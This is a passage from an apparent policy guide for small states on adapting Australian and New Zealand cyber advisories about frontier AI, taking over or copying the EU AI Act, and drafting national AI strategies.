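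The rows based on a paraphrase show which subjects each country covered, but not whether New Zealand changed a "must" to a "should".

The sentence about not needing frontier models is the most valuable one for a small state because it gives officials a reason to spend this year's money on backups and secure logins, without waiting for access to a foreign company's newest product. Neither government rejects AI tools for defence. According to iTnews, Australia schedules them for the medium term, after agencies have fixed the basics, and its cyber security centre warns that badly implemented AI could add risk.

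New Zealand's page drops procurement officers from its intended readers, which looks like a loss. A country that buys most of its software abroad depends on the people who write its contracts, and the page has no real counterpart to the Australian passage on secure procurement and supply chains. NCSC's April advice does mention assurance from suppliers, and the June page tells agencies to review NCSC's guidance on frontier AI, but a purchasing officer would have no obvious reason to open either.

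New Zealand also reworked the Australian annex, which sets out six strategies ranging from securing systems now to modernising them later. NCSC-NZ's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* breaks these into fifteen actions and lists the numbered controls in New Zealand's manual that support each one. Most of the adaptation work went into this list. One action, giving security staff a view of what their systems are doing, has nineteen supporting controls. Four actions have none and are marked "nil": detecting when a system's settings have drifted from the approved ones, and using AI to test software, to assess security and to monitor systems. The last three make up the entire strategy on adopting AI for defence.

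Marking a gap "nil" is good practice because it shows an agency where it has advice but no rule, and gives the manual's maintainers a list of what to write next. But an agency that checks itself only against the manual would never look at the four actions marked "nil".

The sheet has two small faults. It labels the numbers "ISM Control", using Australia's abbreviation for its own manual, so a supplier working in both countries could look them up in the wrong manual. The description of the strategy on preparing for incidents also repeats, word for word, the one on securing systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a version for company boards in August with a proper description of that strategy, which covers plans that keep an organisation working during an incident. The repetition may have come from the Australian annex or from New Zealand's editing. It probably did no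 harm, because the actions listed underneath are correct, but it suggests that nobody read the whole sheet before publication.

In its acknowledgement, NCSC gives the title and version of the Australian text and takes responsibility for any errors. Any borrower should do the same, so that later officials know which document to compare with. New Zealand could work this quickly because nearly every Australian rulebook had a local equivalent. A country without its own security manual would have had nothing to cite in place of Australia's.

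### Force and audit

iTnews called the Australian advisory mandatory. On its page *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*, the Department of Home Affairs describes such advisories as guidance products that help agencies carry out the framework. The two descriptions are compatible if the duty lies in the framework. Australian Government Architecture, a government guide to digital policy, states that most central government bodies, those it classes as non-corporate Commonwealth entities, must apply it. The advisory then tells them which existing duties to deal with first.

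The obligations in New Zealand's text also come from older documents. New Zealand's NCSC writes that agencies "must ensure they are appropriately protected" and "should" treat the listed actions as an immediate priority, but *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) is what binds them, under the mandate of the Government Chief Information Security Officer, a role that NCSC holds. Others may adopt the standards voluntarily. The ten standards apply to systems that an agency needs for normal business and to outward-facing systems connected to them. NCSC chose them using its own assessment of likely attacks, real incidents and talks with agencies, so this part of the borrowed advisory is based on the threats New Zealand itself faces.

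Australia and New Zealand differ more in how they check compliance than in the duties they impose. Australian agencies report each year against the PSPF, and the directorate separately measures how fully they have implemented the Essential Eight, using maturity levels. Australia's National Audit Office has also reviewed agencies and faulted them over these protections. In New Zealand, NCSC assesses compliance with its own standards through the Protective Security Requirements assurance process. Agencies rate themselves on four maturity levels, and NCSC plans to turn the results into a dashboard. A small country may have no other body with the skills to check, but an agency that writes the advice, sets the standard and assesses the results has some reason to judge all three leniently.

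Before copying an ally's security standard, a small state should ask how many of the ally's own agencies meet it, then set a first target that its own agencies can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* reports that 22 percent of government bodies reached level two of the Essential Eight in 2025, even counting substitute protections, up from 15 percent the year before. Yet 92 percent rated as effective overall under the Protective Security Policy Framework. When Australia told its agencies in May to comply with existing rules before anything else, most of them had not yet managed to, even with far more staff than a small state has.

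Neither advisory binds private companies. According to DPMC's *NZ Cyber Security Action Plan 2026-27* (2026), the government is still consulting on rules for critical infrastructure and seeking advice on whether to add civil penalties to the Privacy Act. Until those rules exist, a New Zealand power company can ignore NCSC's advice.

### Small states outside the Five Eyes

The joint guidance on agents carries a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to copy and change it, except for the Australian coat of arms, if they credit the source and say what they altered. A government outside the issuing group, such as Malta's or Fiji's, could therefore publish an adapted version without asking permission, but it could not put the six agencies' names on its changes.

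Some small states do not need to adapt an ally's advisory. Singapore, which belongs to none of these groups, published its own on 15 April 2026, six days after Australia's first advice and eight days before New Zealand's. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the newest models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours. Few countries of six million people have an agency that could write such an advisory in the same month as a much larger ally.

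Linking to an ally's advisory is more common than adapting it. Northern Ireland offers a simple comparison, though it is part of the United Kingdom rather than an ally. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* gives local businesses a few basic steps and links to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's page for the rest.

Samoa, a Pacific state of a little over 200,000 people, adapted a 2024 advisory from Australia, the United States and others by linking to it and adding local information. On 11 February 2025 its computer emergency response team, SamCERT, warned about APT40, a hacking group that Australia and its allies connect to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Islands Business' *China-backed APT40 hacking group blamed for cyber attacks on Samoa*, the notice called APT40 state-sponsored without naming China, but the linked advisory names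 the ministry. SamCERT added that recent campaigns seemed to target Pacific networks specifically, and described how the group's malware stays hidden while it takes data. China denies responsibility for such attacks.

Samoa's notice was the first time a Pacific island state had formally attributed hacking to a group linked to China. The Strategist's *The Pacific needs greater cyber resilience as malicious actors break into networks* gives Australian training part of the credit. It contrasts Samoa with its larger neighbour Papua New Guinea, whose tax office at first described an attack in January 2025 as a "system outage". By linking to its allies' advisory, Samoa could share a politically awkward conclusion while leaving them to defend the evidence. Australia's cyber ambassador praised the notice. Neither account reports whether any Samoan ministry found or removed the hackers because of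 it, which would be a better test of the warning than praise.

Vanuatu uses short notices on a larger scale. By 13 November 2026 CERT Vanuatu had numbered 373 of them, most recently on flaws in widely used foreign software. Three carried that day's date, and one of these concerned a flaw in a Google product released on 22 October. That gap of about three weeks is long given Australia's warning that attackers may need only hours, although the team may alert ministries privately before it posts.

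At an illustrative twenty minutes each, one person could check all 373 notices against a list of the government's software in about 124 hours, or three working weeks. If ten ministries each did their own checking, it would take thirty working weeks in total. A central team could therefore save time by keeping the list and forwarding only the notices that match it.

The region also has a shared network, the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON), which fourteen countries founded so that their incident officials could exchange warnings and tools (Digital Watch, *The Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network established*). Australia funded it and ran the secretariat, while New Zealand took the first chair, with Tonga as deputy and Samoa next in line. Under PaCSON's later *Capacity Building Action Plan*, members set out the help they want and partners fit their offers to it, which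 reverses the usual order. A similar network could adapt an allied advisory once for all its members, so that several small teams would not have to make the same edits.

Samoa again provides the fullest evidence of what happens after borrowing. The *Samoa National Cybersecurity Strategy 2025/26* (Government of Samoa, 2026) reports that cabinet approved an information security policy in 2024, with supporting standards on classifying information and responding to incidents, but that few people know of these standards and no one is required to follow them. It adds that many foreign frameworks seem better suited to large developed countries and often irrelevant to Samoa.

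Samoa's problems are more basic than the ones allied advisories mostly address. It has too few cyber security specialists, and the communications ministry, the telecoms regulator and the police share responsibility without a clear division of roles. Many organisations use pirated software because they can't afford licences. This software often gets no security updates, so advice to patch faster doesn't help them.

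In-person help has worked better than written advisories. During the 2024 Commonwealth summit in Samoa, an Australian team led a temporary monitoring centre with Samoan and New Zealand staff. The centre found specific weaknesses in the traffic between government agencies and the summit's own systems, and Samoan officials learned to use its monitoring tools. An advisory could have recommended network monitoring but could not have identified these weaknesses.

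### How adapted advice fails

Adapted advisories often mistakenly keep controls that refer to a body or document the country does not have. Australia's advisory, for instance, highlights its signals directorate's partnership programme, and the joint guidance on agents directs buyers to American documents on software components. To fix this, the official can underline every proper name in the text and write beside it a local equivalent, a regional one or "none". Anything marked "none" must be rewritten as a plain instruction or cut. For a country without its own manual, New Zealand's ten minimum standards are probably a better source than Australia's control manual, since they cover only the basics and a smaller administration wrote them.

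Advice that assumes an agency has a security team is harder to spot. A search for proper names misses it, and the problem appears only when an agency tries to follow it. The table pairs real recommendations from the joint guidance and New Zealand's action sheet with illustrative versions for a ministry with two IT staff.

| Recommendation | What it assumes | Version for a ministry with two IT staff |
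|---|---|---|
| Stop agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's approval | Someone free to approve | Keep it, and name the post that approves and a stand-in |
| Run several independent systems to monitor an agent | Analysts who read the alerts | Let the agent write drafts only, and have one named person read its log every Friday |
| Test agents by attacking them | Skilled testers | Buy only from a supplier that hands over its own test results, and start with a task whose mistakes staff can reverse |
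| Apply patches within timeframes based on risk | Licensed software and someone to judge the risk | Switch on automatic updates, and replace unlicensed programs first |
| Rehearse plans for incidents and recovery | A plan, and time to exercise it | Restore one essential system from backup twice a year and record how long it took |

The simpler measures in the right-hand column give somewhat less protection. A weekly review of the log will miss an attack that lasts an hour, so the measures in the second row also limit the damage the agent can do. If the simpler version of a measure leaves a real danger, the ministry should not use the agent for that task.

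The easiest mistake is to endorse an advisory without following up, because publishing it feels like the end of the job. A government signs a statement or posts a link, the minister mentions it in a speech, and nobody asks hospitals whether they changed anything. Costa Rica had access to an allied warning about Conti's methods seven months before the gang attacked, and Samoa's cabinet approved the country's 2024 policy.

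Before an agency puts its name to an ally's advisory, it should record which official will follow up, which organisations must receive the advisory, and a date about three months later for checking. On that date, the official asks each organisation which of its systems can be reached from the internet, which of them no longer receive updates, and when it last restored its records from a backup and whether that worked. In a small state this might take fifteen phone calls, and the agency uses the answers to update its threat model. If nobody has time to make the calls, the agency should ask its ally to lend it someone before it requests another document.

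## Taking over EU law on AI

Small states have less freedom with EU law than with an ally's advisory, which they can adapt one month and withdraw the next. How much less depends on their treaties with the EU. Norway has promised to adopt most single-market law, Montenegro must adopt nearly all EU law before it can join, and New Zealand does not have to adopt the AI Act. Officials should establish their own country's position before reading the Act, because it determines which decisions they can still make.

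### Bound, expected to align, or free

| Position | Examples | Can the country refuse the AI Act? | What its government still decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU member | Malta, Estonia | No, the Act applies directly | Which authorities enforce it, and penalties within the Act's limits | European Commission, EU Court of Justice |
| EEA state | Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | In theory, at the risk of losing part of the EEA Agreement | The same, plus any adaptations the three states negotiate | EFTA Surveillance Authority, EFTA Court |
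| Candidate for membership | Moldova, Montenegro, Albania | Only by giving up on joining | Which parts to adopt before joining, and when | European Commission, in yearly reports and in the negotiations |
| Free to copy or decline | Switzerland, New Zealand | Yes | Everything | Its own parliament and courts |

These positions concern a country's own law, since the Act also applies to any foreign company whose AI systems people use in the EU. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) makes this point about Norway, which has no AI law in force. Since 2 August 2026, a Norwegian company that shows the same deepfake advertisement in Oslo and Copenhagen has had to label it in Copenhagen under EU law, but no AI law requires a label in Oslo.

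### How an EU act becomes Norwegian law

The three EEA states belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a trade bloc whose fourth member, Switzerland, stayed out of the EEA. An EU regulation reaches the three states in six steps.

1. *Comment.* The Commission marks a proposal as relevant to the EEA. The three states can send experts and submit comments. Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, observes that Norway nevertheless had no vote on rules that could protect its workers against harmful algorithms.
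2. *Examination.* Once the EU has adopted the act, the three states look for passages that need adapting. Powers that an act gives to the Commission are the usual difficulty, because the three answer to their own surveillance authority. The AI Act is a hard case, since only the Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models and the two sides have to settle who would do that for Norway.
3. *Negotiation.* The three agree a common draft and send it to the EU, where large adaptations need the member governments' approval.
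4. *Decision.* The EEA Joint Committee, which includes the EU and the three states, adds the act to an annex of the EEA Agreement. The three have to speak with one voice there, so hesitation in Liechtenstein can hold up Norway.
5. *Parliamentary consent.* If the decision requires new legislation, Norway's parliament, the Storting, has to approve it before it binds the country.
6. *National law.* The Agreement obliges the states to take over a regulation "as such", without rewriting it. Norway and Iceland pass a short act declaring that the regulation applies as law, and add clauses on authorities and penalties. In Liechtenstein the regulation applies once the committee's decision takes effect, although the government still has to name the authorities.

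Norway started on the sixth step early. It sent out a draft AI law for consultation in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring it into force in late summer 2026. By August the law was delayed. Karianne Tung, then the digital minister, told the news agency NTB that she hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on talks with the EU about adaptations and on when the Act entered the EEA Agreement. The Storting's information service still found that date unclear. In October the ministry opened another consultation, on the EU's amendments.

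Tung insisted that AI would not go unregulated during the delay, because data protection, criminal and copyright law already cover much of what people do with it. She has a point, and the EU's own postponement has also limited what Norwegians miss. They have so far gone without the bans on certain practices and the duty to label deepfakes, but the EU will not apply its duties on hiring and credit software before December 2027. A bill that the Storting passes in 2027 could still take effect in time for those.

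### The Commission's warning

In September 2026 Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission's unit for the EEA countries, told the three states that their delays were a legal and political matter as well as a technical one. He rejected the idea that the EEA has a built-in time lag, which the Agreement does not mention. According to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles*, the backlog of EU acts had grown from 506 in 2014 to 671, the highest ever.

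EFTA officials blame the volume and complexity of EU law. Marit Schage Andria, who directs EFTA's work on the single market, said that EFTA registered 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. At those rates, the current backlog equals about ten months of new acts, down from 15 to 20 months in 2014. By this measure the three states have become faster, though the average is little use to a company waiting for a particular act.

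Some delays are unrelated to volume. Norway did not properly implement a 2008 EU directive on postal services until 2016, six years after the deadline. Its government had announced in 2011 that it would refuse the directive, and a new government dropped the refusal two years later. The Agreement allows a refusal, but the EU can then suspend the part of the Agreement that the act belongs to. No EEA state has yet let a dispute reach that point. Iceland took until 2025 to implement a 2002 regulation on genetically modified food.

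Von Lingen was speaking of EEA law in general, and Euractiv's report does not mention the AI Act. But the Act is prominent and raises awkward institutional questions, so it is likely to face a long wait. Iceland's voters had just rejected further talks on joining the EU, which their prime minister read as satisfaction with the current arrangement. All three countries will therefore probably keep adopting EU law through the EEA for years.

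Officials in an EEA state can prepare for EU law on AI before the Joint Committee decides on it. The main text will barely change when it becomes national law, so they can already translate it, choose and train the supervisors, and write guidance for companies. The ministry can also instruct its own departments to follow the bans and labelling rules now, which needs no decision in Brussels.

### Candidates for membership

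Moldova, Montenegro and Albania, which each have between about 600,000 and 2.5 million people, want to join the EU. Their association agreements already commit them to bring their laws gradually into line with the EU's. The Commission and the candidate's officials first go through EU law chapter by chapter, a process called screening. The candidate then sets out a programme with dates, and the Commission reports on its progress every year. Officials keep track with a *table of concordance*, which lists each article of the EU text beside the national clause that carries it out. The table is worth copying even in a country with no plans to join, because an empty cell shows what a borrowed law left out.

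EU law can change while a candidate country is negotiating to join. Montenegro provisionally closed its negotiating chapter on digital policy in December 2024, when the AI Act had been in force for four months and none of its duties yet applied. The EU can reopen a provisionally closed chapter if the candidate falls behind on newer law. Montenegro hopes to join in 2028, just as the EU's postponed duties on high-risk systems take effect, so it may have to apply them almost from its first day as a member.

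When Montenegro joins the EU, the AI Act will apply directly, and any Montenegrin copy of it will become a nuisance because two laws will cover the same subject in slightly different words. A candidate country that copies the Act should therefore provide for the copied duties to lapse on accession, while keeping the clauses that name authorities and set penalties. An administration of Montenegro's size might do better to legislate before accession only on the authorities, the bans and the labelling rules, and let the rest take effect with membership.

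Aligning with EU law before membership also helps companies less than they may expect. A Montenegrin firm selling hiring software in the EU is still a foreign supplier, and the Act will require it to appoint a representative there even if Montenegro has copied every article. The main gain is a better report from the Commission, which tempts governments to pass the law without staffing the regulator. This is the mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues warned about. Albania's government announced in 2023 that it would use AI to translate EU law and find conflicting Albanian provisions. This may save a small legal service months of work, but the regulator would still need staff.

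### Countries that can decline

New Zealand and Switzerland can decide on the merits whether to adopt EU law on AI. Data protection law is the obvious precedent. The EU can declare another country's data protection "adequate", which lets companies send personal data there without extra safeguards. New Zealand has had this status since 2012. The prospect of an adequacy decision gave many governments a concrete reason to imitate the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

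The AI Act offers no comparable reward to a country that copies it. The closest thing is a provision that lets assessment bodies from outside the EU do the work of EU ones, but only if their country has an agreement with the EU. A country that is free to choose should therefore adopt the Act's rules only where it wants them for its own people.

Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws where necessary, but not to adopt the EU's AI Act. The convention is binding, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it covers AI systems in general, so signing it gives countries no specific duties on general-purpose models. They found only one Swiss document with rules on such models. An expert who reviewed their findings said this was because Switzerland relies on the AI Act's reach outside the EU.

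This reliance costs nothing and may work quite well for products that suppliers also sell in Germany. It does not protect a Swiss person assessed by software that only Swiss customers buy. It also depends on suppliers giving Swiss customers the European version, which the law does not require.

### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Researchers call this spread *de facto* when it happens through firms and *de jure* when it happens through other countries' laws. Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the effect, and AI meets some of them better than others.

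*Market size.* Companies must want access to the EU badly enough to accept its rules. The EU market clearly meets this condition for AI. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, points to its 450 million consumers and the purchasing budgets of European governments.

The EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning the ability to write workable rules and enforce them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, rated this capacity as high and thought that customers might treat EU compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product. The record since then is weaker. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems partly because technical standards, guidance and national supervisors were not ready.

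*Stringency.* *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* explains that EU rules must be strict enough that a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than others on at least some points, and it is. But a company that meets strict EU rules may still not comply with rules of a different kind. For example, California's law on frontier developers uses the categories "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterparts in the AI Act.

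Demand must be inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying the product after regulation changes it or raises its price. European demand for AI seems robust, but suppliers can still delay or withhold a product in Europe while releasing it elsewhere. In 2024 Apple held back new AI features from EU customers for months, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta declined to release a model there that handled images as well as text.

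*Non-divisibility* requires that it be impractical to make one version of a product for the EU and another for everyone else. This is the most disputed condition for AI, and the one that matters most for a small state that hopes to benefit from EU rules without passing any.

### One model, two sets of paperwork

Christoph argued in an April 2026 article, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that the AI Act lacks the GDPR's power to get companies to apply EU rules in other countries. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store data and record consent, and it then made no economic sense to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI supplier, by contrast, can use the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Running two tiers costs little because training the model, the expensive part, happens once.

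He makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing their dangers may eventually require changes to the model itself, and the EU could then shape the model everyone receives if it specified its requirements early enough.

Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in the Global South, argued the opposite in October 2025. The reason, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already apply to the model itself, so signatories will not vary them by market.

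Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that a safety measure built into a model stays with it wherever it is used, but they differ over how far the EU's rules currently require such measures. Much of what the code asks for is testing, documentation and reporting, which supports Christoph. But a company that tests a model to satisfy the EU and finds a danger has little reason to fix it only for Europeans, which supports Iradukunda. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A university in a small state gets no benefit from the code when it downloads a model from a company that has not signed.

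Whether a small state outside the EU benefits from EU AI law without adopting it depends on the type of system. Vendors can easily configure credit-scoring and hiring software country by country, so the state should assume that its citizens will get a version with fewer safeguards unless it requires more. With frontier models, there is a fair chance that its citizens will benefit from safety work done for the EU even if the state passes no similar law.

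In a February article, Christoph suggests how to improve that chance. He thinks the EU's influence depends less on its bans than on whether others can easily reuse its evaluations, documents and incident reports. He proposes a common summary for each test of a model, recording which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, which statistics they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in another country could then use the summary to decide whether the test was good enough, without repeating it.

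His examples are Tokyo and Canberra, but the saving would be largest for a country with one AI official. Without such a format, he expects every jurisdiction to build its own template. He concedes that countries with ambitions in AI may prefer to run their own assessments, even at higher cost, to build skills.

### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Two years before the EU adopted the Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and that the de facto kind was most likely among large American technology companies whose systems would count as high-risk under the Act.

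Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies around the world. Only 13 percent have a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent cite the AI Act, and 47 percent of the companies that cite it are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation describes the Act's effect as visible and significant but not yet broad.

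The percentages can make the numbers of companies seem larger than they are. Thirteen percent of 2,973 is about 390 companies, of which about 205 cite the Act and about 96, or roughly 3 percent of the sample, are based outside the EU. American companies make up 35 percent of the group outside the EU, or about 34 firms, and information technology companies make up nearly 40 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore right about which companies would respond first.

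It is harder to tell why these companies responded. Hajdari's article first describes the non-EU firms as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, then explains that the Act binds any organisation whose systems people use in the EU. The location of a company's headquarters therefore doesn't show whether the Act binds it. A Swiss bank with German customers may cite the Act because it has to comply. A Brussels effect would mean that the bank also follows the Act for its Swiss customers, which the figures do not measure.

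Citing the Act is also an easy standard to meet. Of all the companies, only 12.4 percent have a policy that requires a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how the review happens. Fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that the Act should be judged by whether people can challenge a harmful decision, whatever companies write in their policies.

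Governments have copied the EU's AI Act less than the forecast suggested. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators, all of them larger countries. Peru has passed two AI laws that follow the EU's model, but analysts doubt that it has the oversight to enforce them. Canada and Brazil drafted similar bills, but Canada's died when parliament's session ended in January 2025, and Brazil's has been in the legislature for more than three years. Chile's government modelled a bill closely on the Act, but universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at the hearings. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in that form.

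Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, argues that the Act should spread less than the GDPR did because it relies on institutions that only the EU has and reflects compromises among European politicians. Almada still expects it to be influential as a source of lessons for other countries. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, treats the Act as one approach among several in a cooperative, open-ended exchange between regulators. If Crum is right, a small state can adapt the Act instead of copying or ignoring it, and the EU may learn from its changes.

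### What twenty governments took from the Act

The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues is also the most detailed account of which EU ideas have spread. Five researchers recorded the provisions on general-purpose AI in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills they read in June and July 2026. An AI model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. The survey covers 101 documents and 382 provisions.

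None of the twenty countries in the sample is very small. Singapore is the smallest, followed by Switzerland and Israel. The sample still shows what governments with more staff than those of Malta or Montenegro chose to copy and what they left out.

Small states have mostly borrowed from EU law on AI without making the provisions legally binding. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of these and Brazil for 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Only the EU and South Korea have brought into force a general duty on developers to assess their models' risks.

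They also left out new institutions. Of 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, 113 existed before they took on that role. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Governments created 31 bodies specifically for AI, but only four of these have enforcement powers, and one of the four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. A small state that assigns AI to its bank supervisor and data protection office is doing what almost all states do.

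The Act sorts AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by what they can do. Governments elsewhere have adopted its high-risk class for AI systems, but no other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted its general-purpose class by name. Schwab and colleagues think these governments may have had their own reasons for regulating how AI is used instead of the models themselves, and point out that they have in effect already made the shift Leicht recommends.

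South Korea, a far larger country, is a partial exception. Its law, like the EU's, sets a threshold of computing power for the largest models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model between the two thresholds is therefore in the EU's strictest class but not in Korea's. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no law outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean law as doing so.

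The study has limits that matter to borrowers. The researchers looked only at provisions on general-purpose AI, so they record only prohibitions for Peru, which CEPA counts as the most faithful imitator. They acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU covers them best. They also coded documents rather than observing practice, which can differ. For example, an expert on Japan told them that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

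### Four ways to write it into law

A government can draw on the AI Act by copying the whole text, taking selected parts, referring to the EU text or recognising assessments made under it. The sample clauses below use the earlier example of a country of three million, outside the EU and the EEA, where banks refuse loans on the advice of imported software.

| Technique | Clause for the loan problem | What it saves | What it leaves unsolved |
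|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The whole Act, with the country's name in place of "Union" | Arguing over policy choices | Every mention of an EU body, and staff for every job |
| Selected parts | "A lender that scores applicants with software shall appoint a trained person who can overrule it, and shall keep its logs for six months." | Staff | Duties that depended on the parts left out |
| Reference | "High-risk system means a system listed in Annex III to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689." | Drafting | Which version applies, and in what language |
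| Recognition | "A lender may rely on an assessment that is valid under that Regulation." | Checks before sale | Whether the software works on local applicants |

**Full copy** is quick to draft but slow to put into practice. The Act relies on European bodies to write its technical standards, on the Commission to publish guidelines and maintain a database of high-risk systems, and on accredited assessors. In a copy, these references are to institutions that don't exist or to foreign bodies with no duty to respond. Full copy makes sense for a candidate country close to joining the EU. Elsewhere, it commits a small administration to more tasks than any other approach.

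Most countries that are free to choose do better to adopt selected parts of the Act, but its articles depend on one another. For example, the Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to follow the supplier's instructions, which another article requires the supplier to write. If a small country adopts only the first duty, and applies it to lenders, a bank that buys scoring software from a supplier with no EU customers may have no instructions to follow. The country can fix this by adding a clause that forbids lenders to use scoring software that comes without instructions. Officials can find such gaps by listing, for every article the country keeps, the other articles it mentions.

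Schwab and colleagues break an incident reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how long the reporter has, and what happens if nobody reports. Only three provisions in their sample state both a deadline and a consequence, and two of those come from the EU. A state borrowing a reporting duty should take particular care to copy all four elements, since it can otherwise expect few reports.

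Small states often plan to put such duties into guidance from an existing regulator, and that can work well. Central banks and financial supervisors account for 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable guidance, because supervisors will use their next inspection to challenge any bank that ignores them. But an existing duty to report may apply only after a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment. Software that wrongly refuses a thousand loans causes none of these, so the supervisor has to name wrongful refusals as a reportable event.

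Referring to EU law keeps a country's own law short and gives companies a definition they already know. The drafter has to choose between a static reference, which fixes the EU text as it stood on a given date, and a dynamic one, which follows every later change. A dynamic reference lets the EU change the country's law without its parliament, which some constitutions may not allow. Language is a smaller problem. The EU publishes its law in 24 languages, and a country whose people speak none of them has to publish an official translation or bind its citizens to a text they cannot read.

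**Recognition** lets a state rely on another's assessments, but it can be one-sided. In May 2021, as talks on a broader treaty collapsed, the EU declined to update the part of its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland that covered medical devices. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there. Switzerland still chose to accept European certificates because its hospitals needed the devices. A small state should not build an industry that depends on the EU recognising its assessments.

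Iradukunda proposes a way for a country to borrow enforcement too. It could record serious incidents using the categories of harm in the EU's code of practice and share the records with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluation, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Iradukunda notes a drawback, which is that the better-resourced partner sets the agenda and the methods.

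The cheapest good solution to the loan problem probably combines three of the techniques. The bank regulator takes the lender's duties from the Act, borrows the EU's definition of credit scoring by static reference, and accepts European documents as evidence, while keeping the right to test the software on local applicants.

### Copying the weaknesses

The Act is built like product safety law. A supplier shows before sale that a system meets technical requirements, much as a manufacturer does for a lift or a toy. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that this approach protects fundamental rights only in part, and that countries which follow the EU's model will adopt the same partial protection.

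In the loan case, for example, a safety assessor can check whether the scoring software is accurate and well documented. But the fairness of refusing a woman a loan because people in her district often default is a question about rights. The answer depends on how the bank uses the score and what she can do about it, so a certificate issued before the software is sold cannot settle the question. The certificate may even hurt her case if a court assumes that a compliant system is fair.

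Inside the EU, other laws make up for some of this, including the GDPR, directives against discrimination and a charter of fundamental rights that courts enforce. A country that copies the AI Act alone gets its product safety rules without those laws. Before copying it, the official should check whether a refused loan applicant can already demand her data, allege discrimination and go to court. If she cannot, the official should address those gaps before any duties on suppliers. The Act does give applicants the right to have a lender explain the role that a high-risk system played in its decision. That right is easy to overlook among more than a hundred articles, and a country could adopt it without the rest of the Act.

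Some problems with copying EU law depend on the country copying it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects critics' concerns that EU-style rules may not suit developing countries' social norms, economies or ability to enforce the law. The EU's list of high-risk uses reflects what worried European legislators between 2021 and 2024. Its rules on police use of facial recognition came out of a long dispute between the European Parliament, which wanted a near-total ban, and governments that wanted exceptions. A Pacific island state could enact the near-total ban instead of copying exceptions that were negotiated without it and for much larger police forces.

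## Writing a national AI strategy from foreign models

When a government borrows an EU rule, someone eventually has to enforce it. A national AI strategy seldom creates duties to enforce, so drafters can copy almost anything into one. They also have many strategies to copy from. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) counted more than 80 countries that had released official AI strategies by mid-2025.

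*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) divides the contents of a strategy into goals, approaches and principles. Goals are what the government wants to achieve, approaches are how it plans to achieve them, and principles are the standards it promises to keep while doing so. For example, a health ministry might want patients to get their X-ray results sooner (the goal), buy software that reads the scans (the approach), and require a doctor to confirm every result (the principle). A drafter who copies only the principle ends up with a rule about software that the government has no plans to buy.

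### Who writes it

In small states, a few officials in the economics or digital ministry usually write the strategy, often with outside help. Consultants may reuse phrases from their last client's strategy, and donors and UN bodies bring their own priorities. Rwanda, a larger country of about 14 million people, wrote its national AI policy with support from Germany's development agency, GIZ, and the nonprofit The Future Society. Someone in the ministry has to be able to revise any text that outsiders help write.

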